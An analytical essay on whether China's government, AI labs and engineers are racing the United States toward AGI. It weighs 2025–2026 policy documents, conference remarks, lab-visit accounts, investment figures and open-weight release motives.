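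The finished report, which Li delivered in March, reaffirmed AI+ and promised wide use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers. Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the drafting group, said the aim was to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing strength and huge market, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. ChinaTalk's sceptic, one of two invented characters who debate whether China is racing, jokes that if Liang had asked for a push towards AGI, he didn't get it. No public record shows that he did ask, and in 2024 he had said that DeepSeek's problem was access to chips.

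Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made his remark about international competition the next day, 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025) translates it as a promise not to engage in "excessive" competition, while Geopolitechs translates the word as "unrestrained". Either version allows plenty of ordinary competition. Ding compared AI policy to driving on a motorway, where nobody dares to accelerate without working brakes. He said the main purposes of Chinese AI were economic transition, modernisation and a better life for the population.

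Ding's remark is weak evidence about how Beijing responded to R1, because the world had barely noticed the model when he spoke. He was also addressing foreign executives and politicians, who would have welcomed a promise of restraint. But he said AI would bring revolutionary rather than gradual changes, so he did not base his case for restraint on AI being unimportant.

On 17 February, Xi held a meeting with private entrepreneurs, the first of its kind since 2018. Liang attended, as did Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma, whose businesses had been a main target of the government's earlier crackdown on technology companies. Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* lists the six entrepreneurs who spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the electronics company Xiaomi. Liang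 was not among them. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reports that technology companies made up a larger share of the guests than in 2018.

Xi used the meeting to tell private companies that the crackdown was over, and DeepSeek's success made it a convenient time to do so. The meeting is little evidence of whether Beijing is racing to AGI. As ChinaTalk's sceptic points out, an invitation from a Chinese leader does not come with funding or even lasting favour. Ma was a premier's honoured guest in 2013, years before the crackdown.

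### The Politburo session of April 2025

The study session on 25 April is better evidence of the leadership's priorities, because Xi chose the topic and spoke about AI at length. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. The headline of the state news agency's summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), calls for self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications and orderly development.

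Xi said that China must face its shortcomings directly. He said that winning superiority in AI would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, as well as Chinese-made chips and software. He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system and a huge market, and said that companies should lead innovation. He also called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of danger and respond to emergencies. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the summary.

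In *China's AI Strategy*, Rinehart (2025) interprets the session as a choice of adoption over AGI. The headline supports this, but Rinehart quotes the summary without its passage on winning superiority through basic research and chips. Xi wanted China to be strong in both research and applications, so the session was neither the choice Rinehart describes nor the endorsement of AGI that the Jamestown Foundation sees.

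### The AI+ plan of August 2025

The State Council dated its AI+ plan 21 August 2025 and published it on 26 August, according to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, the plan calls for the adoption rate of new AI applications such as agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and "intelligent terminals" (devices with built-in AI) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan also calls for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

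It is hard to tell what would count as meeting these targets because, as ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* points out, they have no objective metric. An adoption rate could refer to people, companies or devices, and an official might reach 90 percent by counting every phone with an AI assistant. The targets still matter because they give ministries and provinces a reason to design programmes that show progress. According to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a later plan for AI in manufacturing directs officials to select 1,000 model companies, a target they can count.

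The State Council also called for more data, compute and talent, for research into various approaches to AI, and for open-source development. It put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating the plan. ChinaTalk compares the plan with the one the Trump administration published a month earlier. The American plan mentions national security 24 times and refers often to dominance, while the Chinese plan mentions national security once, in a passage on domestic governance, and does not mention the military. A public plan for civilian ministries would probably avoid these subjects anyway, so the comparison is evidence about the purpose of AI+, not about everything Beijing wants from AI.

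Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, helped draft the plan. In an interview on 8 September, Zhou said the drafters agreed throughout that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk, according to ChinaTalk. The plan fits this view, with one item on safety near the end and many pages on how to speed up the use of AI.

Zhou's remark sounds like the American argument that slowing down is more dangerous than speeding up, but that argument usually depends on a rival who would take the lead, and Zhou doesn't mention one in the quoted remark. A country with an ageing population and slowing growth could fear a lack of development even if it had no competitors. Still, Zhou's "lack of development" could easily include falling behind the United States. His emphasis also differs from that of Ding, who put brakes first at Davos. Both men were describing a balance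 between development and safety, but AI+ focuses mostly on development.

### Eddie Wu's speech and the official silence

In September 2025, a month after the plan appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went much further than any of these officials. In a speech quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, he called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba also planned to make its Qwen models the Android of the AI era, an open system on which other companies would build.

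Earlier in the year, Wu had given a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He expected it to do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and since wages make up about half of the world's economic output, he thought AGI would create the world's largest industry. His argument does not depend on beating the United States. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it profits when customers believe they will need far more of it.

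The Jamestown Foundation cites Wu's speech and the release of R1 as signs that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. But the speech gave the opinion of one company's chief executive, which is weak evidence of the Party-state's view. Officials evidently tolerated it, which suggests that AGI was not a forbidden subject, but in the same months China's leaders described their goals for AI without mentioning AGI or superintelligence. The leaders may have doubted that either was close, wanted to avoid alarming Washington, or been content to let companies pursue AGI at their own expense.

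They could also have seen AI as transformative without thinking in terms of AGI. The scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, considers AI's disruption of the world economy at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. A government that agreed would have good reason to invest heavily in AI even if it never expected a machine to match people at everything.

### What the documents support

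The Jamestown Foundation's best evidence comes from local governments. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to pool compute from several clouds, fund research on large models and explore new paths towards AGI, including robots and systems modelled on the brain. Anhui province had a three-year plan for "general AI", with subsidies that could reach millions of dollars per winning project. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme with five branches, including AI for science and brain-inspired AI.

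ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that the details of local plans are mostly about healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. The Jamestown Foundation's own summary of the Beijing measures includes a similar list. So local governments were funding research into more general AI, but they were also attaching a fashionable term to projects they wanted anyway.

The case is weaker for national documents. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for both general large models and models for particular industries. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that this wrote AGI into industrial strategy. But V3 was already a general large model, since it handles many subjects, and nobody claims that V3 was AGI. The foundation also argues that AI+, the State Council's plan for agents and foundation models, amounts to a national benchmark for "applied AGI", although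 none of the passages it quotes from the plan contains the term. It also thinks Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo presupposed AGI without naming it. If a document counts as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI whether or not it mentions AGI, no document could count against the theory.

On the other side, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in *The Wire China* that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and regard today's methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. They name none of these advisers, and at least one prominent scientist sounded more confident. Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He also called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. No one else in the debate quotes anything closer to official race rhetoric,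 but Gao runs a large state laboratory and so has an interest in saying this.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that the leadership had not made AGI a national priority or target is better supported. No one in the debate has cited a 2025 national document that sets a date, a budget or a test for AGI, while the adoption targets have dates and percentages.

### Money and chips

The believer in ChinaTalk's debate points to Alibaba's budget, the Bank of China's 1 trillion yuan and a $47 billion state fund for the chip industry. The sceptic compares these sums with American ones. Alibaba's plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while in 2024 Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital investment, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion. The gap between Chinese and American start-ups was even wider. In early 2025 no major Chinese AI start-up that had taken outside investment was worth more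 than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion.

The sceptic is right that China was not spending as if it meant to reach AGI first. But export controls may explain part of the shortfall, since an investor might reasonably refuse to pay for a giant data centre that the company could not fill with chips. The chip fund does not settle whether Beijing was racing to AGI either, because a government that wanted only to end its dependence on foreign suppliers would have set up the same fund.

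How Chinese companies used their chips is more telling. The sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but no one in China had built even one such cluster. The chips were scattered among smaller data centres, many of them underused.

This overstates what China could have done. Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made over a million H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, in the nine months to January 2025. The H20 is better suited to running models than training them, so a million of them would not have matched a million of the chips American labs were using. But a government in a hurry could have concentrated the country's better chips.

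### Whether anyone was directing a race

The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing organises its effort differently. It describes a "new national system" in which the state builds data centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Xi invoked this system at the April session, but the Party uses the phrase for state-led technology efforts in general, and in the same speech Xi said companies should lead innovation.

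In the 1950s and 1960s, China ran a centralised crash programme that developed an atomic bomb, missiles and a satellite, and is still known there as "two bombs, one satellite". ChinaTalk notes that Xi praises this kind of mobilisation in the abstract but has not applied it to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also find no sign of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They take an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection as a sign that the state was loosening its control.

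The state also spread its support among rival approaches to AI. Shanghai's programme had five branches, the Beijing institute for AGI favoured methods that need little data, and CSET notes that AI+ promotes research into several paths. This makes sense if officials thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, or that China should not rely entirely on the approach that needs the most American chips. If the government had believed that large language models would reach AGI within a few years, it would more likely have concentrated its money on them.

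Regulation also suggests that speed was not Beijing's overriding goal. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before it could offer it to the public. ChinaTalk reports that some companies still spent several months on the licensing process in early 2025. Under the AI+ plan, officials were supposed to tolerate mistakes, but companies still needed licences.

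ChinaTalk concludes that the sceptic has the stronger case overall, especially on government policy, and the AI+ plan released a few months later supports that view. ChinaTalk also warns against treating "China" as a single actor. Liang and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, wanted to build AGI, while officials wanted practical results and investors wavered. Much of the disagreement goes away when the claims are about particular people instead of the whole country. By the end of 2025, some Chinese companies were clearly trying to build AGI with government help, but there was little evidence that the government was racing to get there first.

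### Whether adoption helps or hinders frontier research

The Jamestown Foundation argues that adoption and frontier research support each other. If so, putting AI in factories would also help China build better models, and AI+ would not be evidence that Beijing had chosen adoption over frontier research.

R1 is a good example of frontier research helping adoption. Guo and colleagues used about 800,000 examples, most generated during R1's development, to train six smaller models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A hospital or factory that couldn't afford to train a reasoning model could use one of these for free.

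Adoption is less certain to help in return. It can bring in revenue, but DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at close to cost, and companies that download the weights and run them on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing. Alibaba was better placed to benefit because it rents out the computers on which customers run open models.

Adoption might also supply material for training. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning needs hard problems, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute. They had done little of this training on software engineering because checking the results took too long. Factories and software companies that adopt AI could supply both the problems and the checks, because they have many difficult tasks with measurable results. It is unclear whether this happened in 2025, as neither the Jamestown Foundation nor its critics give an example.

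Adoption and research compete for compute. A chip serving customers cannot train a new model at the same time, and Chinese companies had fewer good chips to divide between the two than their American rivals. The H20 is much better at serving customers than at training, which reduces the conflict, but DeepSeek was using the same pool of chips for research, training and customers. The State Council set targets for adoption but none for frontier models, so an official allocating scarce compute in 2025 had a clearer reason to favour adoption.

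## 2026: What engineers and founders in Chinese cities say about the race

### The AGI-Next meeting in January

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. Its panel included three people who build China's leading models: Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai; Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. They spoke in Chinese to a Chinese audience, so they had less reason than usual to tailor their remarks to foreigners.

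ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the meeting, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) is a looser translation of the panel. The two translations match on the main answers but differ in some details.

Tang warned against overconfidence in his own talk. Some people, excited about China's open-weight models, thought the country had overtaken the United States. According to ChinaTalk, Tang replied that the gap "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. A ranking of open models leaves out China's strongest competitors. Geopolitechs paraphrases Tang more mildly, as saying the gap may not have narrowed. The AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) mentions a risk that the gap will widen.

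Tang's warning is more believable because Z.ai had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and a founder with new shareholders would normally want to sound confident. But stressing how far behind China is can also help win support. Tang said the government could help by giving talented people more time for research, and the moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the panel by calling for more money and compute for China's AGI industry.

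Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Lin called it a dangerous question. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 percent, which he considered already very optimistic. Tang gave no number, but said that China still had a gap in research, especially in company labs, and that younger Chinese researchers were far better than his own generation and willing to take risks.

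Yao based his optimism on the fast-follower argument and compared AI with electric cars. Yet when Li asked which company would lead the next big change in method if it came in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. The two answers are compatible, since a company can become the best in the world at something it did not invent. But Yao thought that leading a change in method might be the core problem China still had to solve.

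Yao said China needed a breakthrough in lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and more business customers willing to pay for AI. He thought a shortage of people willing to try things that might not work was a bigger problem. Chinese researchers, he said, were confident they could master pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, within months of someone else proving it possible. But few wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, because nobody knew whether it was possible. He also thought Chinese labs paid too much attention to leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less about them.

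Lin worried more about resources. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others used much of theirs on the next generation of models, while his side needed most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments. He also recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still have the same basic design in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip. He told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The design did not change, and by 2026 he regretted not having pushed them harder.

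In an exchange that appears in Geopolitechs's version but not ChinaTalk's, Li asked Lin whether he was afraid of the growing compute gap. Lin answered that he would be fine with not being the best in the world as long as his models solved real problems. No other leading Chinese engineer came closer to rejecting the race in public, though Geopolitechs condenses many of the answers, so these may not be his exact words.

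The panellists did think about overtaking the Americans, but they treated Li's question as one about leading an industry. They talked about electric cars and WeChat. Nobody in either translation argued that China had to reach AGI before the United States or described what would happen if it did not. In his own talk, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot gave a different reason for building AGI. He quoted a conversation with his company's model, Kimi, to the effect that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

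### The lab visits in April

At the end of April, a group of writers and researchers, mostly from the United States and Britain, spent nine days visiting AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. One member, Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Afra Wang, who had interviewed the engineer H the year before and was the only member of the group who grew up in China, wrote *Mandate of AI* (2026) about what they saw.

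They had unusually good access. Kevin Xu, another member of the group, estimated in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that they talked to researchers from about 85 percent of the leading labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance. They met some in large conference rooms and others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. However, China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* points out that the visitors generally met only a few people at each company.

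Many of the researchers they met were doctoral students in their mid-twenties. Their job title was "intern", but they stayed for a year or two and had the same access to data and compute as full-time employees. Most had studied only in China. They did not set their companies' strategies, which matters when their answers differ from their founders'.

Lambert found the researchers devoted to building the best model. Many seemed confused that he would ask about AI's economic effects or long-term risks. He wrote that the harsh geopolitical talk common in the United States had not affected them at all. He often heard about government help, but with too few details to judge how much it mattered. He saw no sign that top officials were influencing technical decisions.

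Wang went further and wrote that AI people in China don't think about the race. Almost nobody she met in the labs thought they were close to matching Silicon Valley. Staff were using Anthropic's Claude through workarounds because it is not officially available in China. People at several labs proudly showed the visitors screenshots of Elon Musk or Nvidia's Jensen Huang praising a Chinese model. One founder told her that the best talent was still leaving China.

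These details show that people in the labs were thinking about the United States all the time, since they used American tools and chose their priorities partly by watching American companies. According to China Chatbot, one researcher relied on Western evaluators to judge new models because Chinese benchmarks were unreliable. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who was on the same trip, reports in *Eight Days in China* (2026) that engineers wanted to rank highly on public leaderboards, where their models compete with both Chinese and American ones. So Wang's claim is too strong if "the race" includes professional competition, but more plausible if it means a struggle between two countries in which the first to build AGI wins.

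### Work culture or politics

The visitors disagreed about why the researchers had so little to say about politics and society. Lambert mainly pointed to work culture. He thought Chinese researchers had less ego than American ones, were more willing to do unglamorous work and, being students, had fewer old assumptions to drop. He first attributed their silence on social questions to humility, but on 7 May he revised the passage to say instead that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how to organise society.

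Wang agrees with Lambert's observation but considers the appeal to Chinese temperament essentialist. She argues that every society decides who may define the future before it decides who will build it. In Silicon Valley the leaders of AI companies claim that role, while in China the state has it and companies are among the means it uses to build that future. Chinese researchers therefore leave questions about jobs, inequality and human purpose to the government and the academics it funds. Xu gives a more practical version of this argument. An American researcher who worries about AI can lobby politicians or go on a podcast, but a Chinese researcher has few such options and so little reason to spend time on the subject.

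If the researchers had no interest in politics, their silence is good evidence that rivalry with the United States does not motivate them, but it is much weaker evidence if they had learned to avoid certain subjects. A patriotic answer was unlikely to get anyone into trouble with the Chinese authorities, but it could have spoiled a meeting with American guests whom the lab wanted to impress.

The labs did want to impress the visitors. China Chatbot quotes an anonymous source in *The Beijing News* who said that Chinese labs had more practical experience than the visitors, leaving aside top companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The source also called the trip a good opportunity to spread Chinese models' influence overseas and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice them.

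Someone who claimed to work at one of the labs commented on Lambert's Interconnects article that tribalism between Chinese labs was real and that people had probably hidden it from him as a visitor. The commenter also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, which they thought requires people who think about society, politics and morality. They wrote that in practice such perspectives often lose out to "a pure engineering mindset" and to "power". This lends some support to both explanations, since the commenter blames the habits of engineers as well as the people above them.

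The employee did not dispute Lambert's claim about geopolitics, but the comment was short. They asked whether the country's engineering culture would help "China build a superintelligence". If the comment is genuine, at least one person in these labs was thinking of superintelligence as something China might build.

Wang and Xu probably explain the silence on social questions better than Lambert originally did, as Lambert's correction suggests. But their explanation doesn't imply that the researchers were secretly eager to beat America. The visitors also had informal conversations over several days, and none of their accounts describes a researcher expressing that eagerness once the formal meeting was over.

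### Whether they expect an intelligence explosion

Being first to AGI matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster without human help, so even a short lead could become permanent.

Researchers in China may take the idea of an intelligence explosion less seriously than those in Silicon Valley, but the evidence is thin. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread scepticism there. The paper quotes only one of them on this, a professor in China, who said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion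 was impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make money.

Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative. They had invited 182 people, and their definition of frontier companies covered only five, all American-owned. Their main finding was that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at frontier companies, who discussed it regularly at work. A professor's impression of Weibo users may therefore reflect the difference between outsiders and lab staff more than the difference between China and the United States.

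The AGI-Next panel is better evidence of what leading Chinese researchers think. Yao said Claude had already written 95 percent of the code for its own project, which he counted as a form of self-improvement. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Lin said progress seemed linear to the people doing the work, even when it amazed the public. Both men accepted that AI was helping to build AI, but neither described a runaway process that would make a short lead decisive.

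Xu reports that when the visitors asked for a definition of AGI in April, researchers at different labs replied in the same words: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" Xu took this as wonder at the idea that a machine could become more capable than its maker. Wang thought it was a safe thing to say in front of Westerners who might write it down. The answer was more ambitious than it sounded, because an AI that could replace these researchers would be able to do AI research. Field and colleagues' interviewees expected that ability to set off an intelligence explosion, if anything did.

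Wang suggests that Chinese thinking about AGI puts more weight on robots and the physical world. She cites the writer Zilan Qian, who contrasts this with Silicon Valley's idea of software that repeatedly improves itself. If intelligence has to develop through contact with factories and hospitals, progress will probably be slower, and a short lead in software will matter less.

### Kai-Fu Lee's argument about profit

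In November 2026, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI told Fortune that Americans misunderstand the goals of Chinese AI companies. He said their primary purpose is to make money, rather than to reach AGI or win a race (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*). Lee noted that people had once doubted the business models of ByteDance, the delivery company Meituan and the online retailer Pinduoduo, which all became giants. He estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best American models.

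Some of what the visitors heard fits this. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Wang's group that he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. Lambert found that even Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi were training general language models, whereas he thought similar American companies would just buy them. He believed the Chinese companies wanted to control the technology that their future products would depend on, which is an ordinary commercial motive.

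Lee's claim is less convincing for DeepSeek, which sold access to R1 at close to cost and whose founder said in 2023 that he could find no commercial reason for its research. Lee may also have his own company in mind, since 01.AI stopped competing at the frontier well before he made this argument. He told Fortune that Chinese companies were venture-funded like American ones and wanted to serve their investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes in reply that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Such investors may want more than a financial return.

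A bigger problem with the argument is that wanting profit can push a company towards the frontier. At AGI-Next, Yao explained why business customers pay so much for the best model. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks a day, and the best model gets eight or nine right while a weaker one gets five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will fail, so someone has to check all ten. That is why many Americans would pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50.

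Yao thought few Chinese businesses would pay such prices, so Chinese companies that sell to businesses often look for customers abroad, where they compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese company could therefore have purely commercial reasons to spend heavily on matching the best American model, but in Washington this would look much like a race.

### Signs of rivalry and national pride

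In June 2026, Tang gave the best-known example of a Chinese founder talking like a competitor. The South Korean journalist 윤 (2026), in *머스크 “中 AI, 내년 3월 미국 따라잡아”…칭화대 교수 “더 빨라”*, traces his remark to a post about an assessment that put Z.ai's GLM about seven months behind Claude. Someone asked Elon Musk when China would match Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, and he guessed the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Xinmei Shen of the *South China Morning Post* took this as a prediction that a Chinese model would match Fable 5 before the end of 2026.

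Tang's June prediction sounds very different from his January warning because he was answering a different question. In January he was describing the gap with the best American models, which keep improving, while in June he was estimating how long it would take to match one model that already existed. Seven months from June is January, so Musk was in effect assuming that the gap would stay about the same. Tang was predicting that it would shrink slightly, and he could have been right without China overtaking anyone.

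Tang also had a product to sell. Z.ai had released its GLM-5.2 model that week, and the company's shares rose by 37 percent on 22 June. Musk added that Anthropic's real strength was usefulness, which shows up more in revenue than in test scores. Tang conceded that China was weak on AI revenue and said that research should concentrate on what intelligence really is. Earlier that month, after the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models, he had said that science must be global and that the path to AGI should not lie behind high walls. He was objecting to exclusion more than calling for a win, although a company that wants access to its rivals' models would say the same.

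Geopolitics probably motivates engineers most directly through resentment of American restrictions. Jasmine Sun, who toured China's technology companies in 2025 and later suggested the April trip, wrote in jasmi.news that export controls only strengthened the patriotic drive of the people she met. One told her that China felt bullied and mentioned a hundred-year scar, an apparent reference to the century in which foreign powers dominated the country. The same person said it was too late to slow China down.

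The visitors in April did not report this mood. It may have faded, their larger and more prominent delegation may have heard more polite answers, or the people Sun spoke to may have been unusually outspoken. Sun still thought Chinese engineers were more practical than American ones, so even in her account, national pride adds to their motivation but is not the main reason they build AI.

Confidence had also grown at home. In a conversation on state television that Alibaba Cloud published in January 2026, the founder Wang Qian recalled that two or three years earlier people kept asking whether his team should work in the United States instead. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates his claim that such doubts had largely disappeared, and that most people now considered China comparable to the United States in talent and frontier research. Few guests would say the opposite on state television,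 but his remark and Afra Wang's observation that nobody felt like an equal can both be accurate. Researchers can believe that world-class work is possible in China and still think the best American labs are clearly ahead.

### Why researchers return or stay

White reports that Chinese students with advanced degrees from Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT no longer join American labs by default. Many go home to start or join companies. A growing share of the best students never apply to American universities, because they prefer Tsinghua or Peking University and want to be close to Chinese labs. White thinks this is because the opportunities in China have become good enough.

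He gives no numbers, and he was meeting people in China, so he could not meet those who had left. The founder who told Wang that the best talent was still leaving may have meant only the top researchers, or may have just been turned down by someone he was trying to hire. Xu's impression that most of the young researchers had studied only in China suggests returnees are a minority among junior staff. White describes a more even mixture, in which people with foreign degrees keep the lab in touch with research abroad and people trained in China often work on making systems run efficiently.

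Yao was the most prominent returnee, but his remarks at AGI-Next do not make clear why he joined Tencent. He had once told audiences in Silicon Valley that autonomous learning was the most important part of artificial superintelligence. When Li asked about his plans at Tencent, Yao talked about products. He wanted the company's chatbot to know more about a user's situation, and he thought Tencent could train coding models on the everyday work of its large staff instead of buying data. These plans could serve a longer-term interest in AGI, but he did not present them that way.

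Chinese researchers may return from the United States to lead a team sooner, live near their families, or avoid American visa rules and suspicion, so returning does not necessarily mean they want China to defeat the United States. Some who stay in China do not have a free choice, given the official advice against travel to the United States and the reports about DeepSeek employees' passports.

### Why they release open-weight models

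Lee told Fortune that market competition is the real reason for China's open-weight models, which American critics sometimes treat as a state strategy to undercut American companies. Most of what engineers say supports him, although they give several reasons of their own.

At AGI-Next, Lin described how Alibaba's Qwen team came to release its small models. The team had built one with 1.8 billion parameters for its own experiments, and a younger colleague proposed publishing it. Lin objected that it was almost useless. The colleague replied that many students could not afford to run anything larger and needed a model to graduate on time. Phone manufacturers later asked for something slightly bigger, and users in Korea and Pakistan wanted their languages included. Outside developers also found faults that the team would never have noticed. For example, when an image editor removed a person,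 it slightly shifted the rest of the picture.

Labs also release open models for publicity, which matters especially to start-ups. China Chatbot reports that a Moonshot researcher said nobody would know who they were without open source. White heard that openness helps labs recruit and gives them credibility abroad. One lab leader told Xu's group that he published models to keep his own researchers honest, because outsiders could then check the researchers' claims about how good a model was.

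Staff outside research, in policy and communications, gave grander reasons. They told China Chatbot that open source was in their company's DNA or that it helped developing countries, which is close to the official line. When China Chatbot asked a well-known Chinese policy expert whether they were worried about open models, the expert paused before saying no. The staff's answers show that companies have learned to describe a commercial decision in terms the government likes, but they don't mean that the government is behind the releases.

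By the spring of 2026, labs disagreed about how open to be. Xu found that the dividing line was often a trillion parameters. Some labs thought it was a waste to publish anything larger, because hardly anyone can run such a model on their own machine, and preferred to sell access through their own cloud services. Others treated openness almost as a religion and thought a lab needed a trillion-parameter open model to be taken seriously. Labs inside large, profitable groups could more easily afford the second approach. If the state had dictated the policy, the labs' need for revenue would probably have had less effect on their choices.

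### What drives founders and what drives staff

Wang lists Liang Wenfeng, Yang Zhilin and MiniMax's Yan Junjie among the founders who have said publicly that they are building AGI. Brookings treats Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American industry does. The staff the visitors met seldom talked about AGI unless asked, and then they often joked. A Moonshot researcher said AGI was the friends you make along the way. A screen in Z.ai's showroom permanently shows the company's progress towards AGI as 42 percent, a reference to the answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

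Junior researchers' curiosity is hard to separate from their career interests. Xu explains that universities have too little compute for ambitious experiments, so professors send their doctoral students to the labs, where they can publish papers. A student fascinated by language models would therefore make the same choice as one who only wants a good publication record. Lambert met researchers who had once considered academic careers and now planned to stay in industry.

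Money seems to matter less to them. White found that ordinary researchers earned far less than American companies offer to stars, and Lambert was struck by how often researchers shrugged off questions about business. But pay that is modest by Silicon Valley's standards can be excellent in Beijing, and few people tell strangers they chose a job for the money. Founders have much more at stake. Once a company takes outside investment or lists its shares, its leaders have to care about revenue, whatever they wanted at the start.

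Both groups fear falling behind, but usually behind other Chinese companies. Nearly every team that Wang's group met admitted to being scared of ByteDance, whose Doubao chatbot has more users than they can hope to reach. Tang said at AGI-Next that Chinese model developers are constantly chasing one another and that a company can lose half a year by making the wrong bet. In a comment on Lambert's article, a reader who had visited Chinese start-ups in late 2025 said that most entrepreneurs had named other Chinese companies as their main competitors.

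Competition within China can still speed up progress towards the American frontier. If ByteDance releases a model as good as the latest Claude, Moonshot has to respond, even if nobody there cares which country is ahead. Much of what looks from Washington like a national effort to catch up may be competition among Chinese companies that all measure their models against American ones.

Pride is strongest about originality. Yao, Tang and Liang have all regretted that China follows paths opened by others, and Lambert met academic leaders who were trying to encourage bolder research. Some technical leaders told him that bolder research would not come soon because it would require changes to education and incentives. The new contributions these people want from China take patience and spare compute, and a government or investor who wanted only to close the gap quickly would push researchers towards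 copying instead.

How the labs divide their chips is a useful check on what their founders say. Some told Xu they split their chips 1:1:3 between pretraining, later stages of training, and research. That ratio leaves out serving customers, so it probably covers only development. Others said they gave about half of all their compute to research. These are private claims to friendly visitors, and Lin had said in January that delivery took up most of his side's compute. But if the claims are roughly right, some Chinese labs are giving up revenue now to build better models later. Lee's account of companies born to make money can explain that only if their investors are patient.

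## March 2026: The Five-Year Plan and the state money behind catching up

### What the plan asks for

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and is the first since ChatGPT appeared. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's forum, counts 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* puts the increase at nearly fivefold, presumably because it counts differently. Almost any government would have written more about AI in 2026 than in 2021, so what the drafters wanted to do with AI matters more than the number of mentions.

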